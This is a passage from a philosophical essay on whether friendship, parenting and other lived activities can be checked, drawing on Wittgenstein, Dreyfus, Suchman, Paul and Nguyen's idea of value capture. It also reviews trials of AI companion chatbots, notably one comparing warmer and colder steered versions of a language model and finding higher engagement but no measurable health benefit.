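But Wittgenstein's argument applies just as much to Sudoku. A pupil could misunderstand "each digit once" as badly as "add 2", yet nobody concludes that Sudoku can't be checked. Wittgenstein remarked that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has followed a rule. The argument separates friendship from Sudoku only if people who understand words like "loyal" and "honest" agree less about how to apply them than people who can count agree about "once". That is plausible in the case of the wedding dress, but not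 in the case of someone who reads out a friend's secret at a party. So the argument shows only a difference of degree, and the clear cases can still be checked.

### Dreyfus and Suchman on skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people rely on a background of know-how that nobody could write out as facts and rules. He and his brother Stuart later described how learners stop relying on rules. A new driver changes gear at the speed her instructor taught her, while an experienced driver changes according to the engine and the hill, and often can't say what she noticed.

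Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, made a similar argument about plans in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). A canoeist above rapids may plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut to the right. In the rapids, she responds to the currents with whatever skill she has. The plan helps her get into a good position to use that skill, but it doesn't specify each stroke.

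Suchman also filmed pairs of people using a photocopier that gave instructions according to a built-in plan. The machine could register only a few things they did, such as pressing a button. When they misunderstood an instruction but pressed a button the plan allowed, the copier continued without detecting the misunderstanding.

Both writers assume that a list of instructions covers only the situations its author foresaw, and that skilled people also act well in unforeseen ones. If this is right, nobody can fully specify in advance what a good parent should do at each moment. For example, a parent may plan to be firm about bedtime, then tell from how her son says goodnight that something happened at school.

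The result can still be checked, because anyone on the bank can see whether the canoeist reaches the calm water below the rapids. Catalini and colleagues' argument about automation relied on the same point. The argument from skill therefore needs Aristotle's distinction to apply to lived activities. When a jazz pianist covers for a bass player who has lost her place, no plan listed the response and no later result will show that it was right, but the other musicians can hear whether it worked.

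Dreyfus also made a stronger claim, that skill isn't a hidden set of rules that a patient researcher could extract. He was criticizing the AI programs of his day, which worked from explicit facts and rules. The claim is less of a problem for systems that learn from examples, as language models do. But a system that learns a skill without a list of rules doesn't give a verifier one to use.

### Paul on experiences that change the standard

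L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices such as whether to have a first child. Paul argues that people can't know what having a child will be like for them until they have one, and that the experience may change what they care about most. If both claims are true, people can't choose in the usual way, by imagining how each future would feel and picking the one they would prefer. Paul suggests that they could choose instead by asking whether they want to discover who they would become.

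Changing preferences also make it hard to say whether the choice turned out well. Suppose a violinist decides before her daughter is born that parenthood will have gone well if she still plays in her quartet every week and sleeps seven hours a night. A year later she does neither, but says that having her daughter was the best decision of her life. The year was a failure by the standard she set beforehand but a success by the one she holds now.

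She can't assume the later standard is correct, because people whom a cult has persuaded to value obedience will also rate the cult highly. The earlier standard isn't clearly correct either, since she wrote it when she knew less. In Majumdar's terms, part of her uncertainty beforehand was subjective, because she had no settled preference for anyone to look up.

One reply is that expectant parents can learn from other people's experience. If surveys found that most new parents with small families nearby were happier than those without, that would be useful to know. Paul answers that an average doesn't predict how a particular person will respond. The same is true of medicines, but patients sensibly use averages when they have nothing better. However, an average satisfaction score combines the answers of people whose standards have changed, so it can't be used to choose between standards.

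A better reply is that the two standards usually overlap. If the violinist becomes severely depressed, or her daughter goes hungry, the year has gone badly by both standards. Many lived activities also change people too little or too slowly for the problem to arise. Someone who joins a weekly card game will probably judge it after a year much as she would have at the start.

### Checking parts and judging wholes

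All three arguments are compatible with checking parts of a lived activity. A social worker can verify that a child has enough to eat, has had her vaccinations and goes to school. If someone promises to drive a friend to hospital at nine, the friend can tell whether he kept the promise. These checks are much better at detecting failure than excellence. If a child is starving, something has gone badly wrong, but a child who passes every check may still be lonely at home.

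Researchers can also measure how people feel over time. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of chatbots that teach the methods of a common talking therapy. Symptoms of depression fell in the short term, while results for anxiety were mixed. In one trial, students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks improved more on a standard depression questionnaire than students who received only information, a moderate difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. Aristotle's classification suits this case well. He counted health as the product of medicine, and a therapy can likewise succeed by relieving depression even if nobody enjoyed the sessions.

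People mostly rely on judgement to assess friendships and performances. A musician can hear that her quartet played better this week, and can often explain why, for example that the viola player finally listened to the others. Someone may decide that a friendship has got worse because the other person rings only when he needs money. These judgements can be wrong, but people give reasons for them and revise them when they notice new evidence. That is enough for these activities to have standards, even without a test that a stranger could apply.

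MacIntyre thought that people without experience of a practice can't judge its internal goods. This seems right about the finer points of a quartet's playing. But insiders also have blind spots. A man whose partner controls his money and chooses his friends may sincerely describe the relationship as close, and his sister, who has much less experience of it, may be the better judge.

### A month of conversations with an AI companion

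Some people now use AI systems for company, which lets researchers measure something like a lived activity under controlled conditions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B by adding different amounts of a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal calculations. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the relationship. Each participant was randomly assigned one version. The researchers also randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and the rest to discuss UK politics. Half of all participants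 had a model that remembered earlier conversations.

The table compares the two warmer versions, which Kirk and colleagues call "relationship-seeking", with the two colder ones. The health scores combine results from standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection, which participants completed before and after the month.

| Measure | When | Warmer minus colder versions |
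|---|---|---|
| Engaging | After each conversation | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Likeable | After each conversation | +5.4 points |
| Helpful | After each conversation | +0.2 points, not significant |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Weekly | +6.0 points |
| Feeling connected and understood | Weekly | +10.3 points |
| More like a friend than a tool | Weekly | +14.5 points |
| Emotional health | Before and after the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
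| Social health | Before and after the month | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

The warmer versions were more appealing and felt more like friends, but they made no detectable difference to health. The trial was large enough to estimate the effect on emotional health precisely, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. A gain of 0.05 would move an average person only from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.

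The warmer versions' lead in engagement also fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Participants' sadness at the end of each week rose over the month, while their feeling of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. But most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access for good, so they may have been reporting sadness about that rather than about the week ending.

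Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of individuals as showing rising sadness and falling liking. The classification depended only on the direction of each trend, so it could count very small changes, and the figure isn't alarming by itself. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern.

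The researchers used a behavioral test as well as questionnaires. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. This is some evidence of attachment, though some people may have said goodbye out of politeness.

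Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did no worse than people in a separate study who had only one conversation, so talking about their feelings may have neither helped nor harmed them. That comparison is less certain because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

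### What the questionnaires couldn't show

The trial measured whether people felt understood, which they can feel even when they have been misunderstood. It couldn't show whether the conversations were good. If a friend tells you that you are treating your brother unfairly, you may rate her poorly that week for likeability and understanding, even though she may have done what a friend should.

Higher wellbeing scores don't show that a friendship is going well either. Someone who spends a month at a dying friend's bedside will probably report poor sleep, low mood and little interest in daily life, so her scores would fall during what she might later consider the most important month of the friendship. Wellbeing is worth measuring for its own sake, but using it to verify friendship would mean wrongly rejecting cases like this one.

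The same point limits what we can conclude about AI companions from the lack of benefit. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such systems mimic relationships without giving the "nourishment that they normally offer". But no group in the trial talked to a human stranger for the same length of time. Twenty short conversations with a person might not have changed the health scores either, and that would not show that human company is worthless.

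Research by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, described by Schoenberger in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, found that AI companions can briefly relieve loneliness. This is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' results, since their warmer versions also improved mood immediately after a conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment with 981 people that found no significant effects from the kind of chatbot or conversation participants were assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

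Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Most used AI mainly for productivity, not for company. Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, spent more time socialising and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they went back to using AI. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers.

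Some participants said they had asked other people for help with things they would normally have given to AI. A check on the task itself would miss what they gained. If a man gets a soup recipe from ChatGPT instead of ringing his mother, the soup may be just as good, but they haven't spoken. The questionnaires showed that people had more contact with each other, but not whether the people they asked for help were pleased or annoyed to hear from them.

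### When a measure takes over

These questionnaires were for the researchers, and the participants had no target to meet. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen writes about what happens when people adopt a measure for themselves. Nguyen (2024) begins *Value Capture* with a relative who had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners on a European holiday with two old friends. The friends wore Fitbits. They refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. Nguyen guesses they never consciously decided that steps mattered more.

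Nguyen calls this value capture. A person starts with values that are rich and subtle, enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and lets the simple version dominate her reasoning. His other examples include university grades, citation rates and likes on Twitter. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he describes people who join a social media platform to connect with others and then become obsessed with its numbers.

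Clear numbers have an advantage in both private thought and public argument, because "I need 3,000 more steps" is easier to defend than "I think the evening might be lovely." According to Nguyen, relying on such numbers leads people to stop working out for themselves what they value. They take their values "off the rack" instead of adjusting them in light of their own experience.

Holmström and Milgrom's worker neglects whatever her employer doesn't measure because she is responding to a bonus. Her own preferences stay the same, so she will presumably go back to her old habits if the bonus ends. Someone whose values have changed, by contrast, may carry on counting steps after the Fitbit breaks. Such changes also make it harder to validate a criterion, because people whose values it has already changed will sincerely say it is the right one.

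Parenthood also changes what people want, and most parents don't regard that as a loss. Nguyen's account suggests how the two cases differ. The violinist's new values came from a year of living with her daughter, and they will keep changing as her daughter grows. The step goal came with a device that thousands of other people wear, and nothing at the opera could have changed it.

Nguyen shows that a simple measure can displace a richer value, but not how often it does. Sometimes a simple reward leads to a richer value instead, as when MacIntyre's child starts playing chess for candy and comes to enjoy the game itself. A lonely widower might resolve to phone one friend every week and mark each call on a calendar. At first he may call mainly to fill the square, but after a few months he may forget the calendar and call because he wants to talk. If he hurries one friend off the phone to fit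 in another before midnight on Sunday, filling the calendar has probably become more important to him than the conversation.
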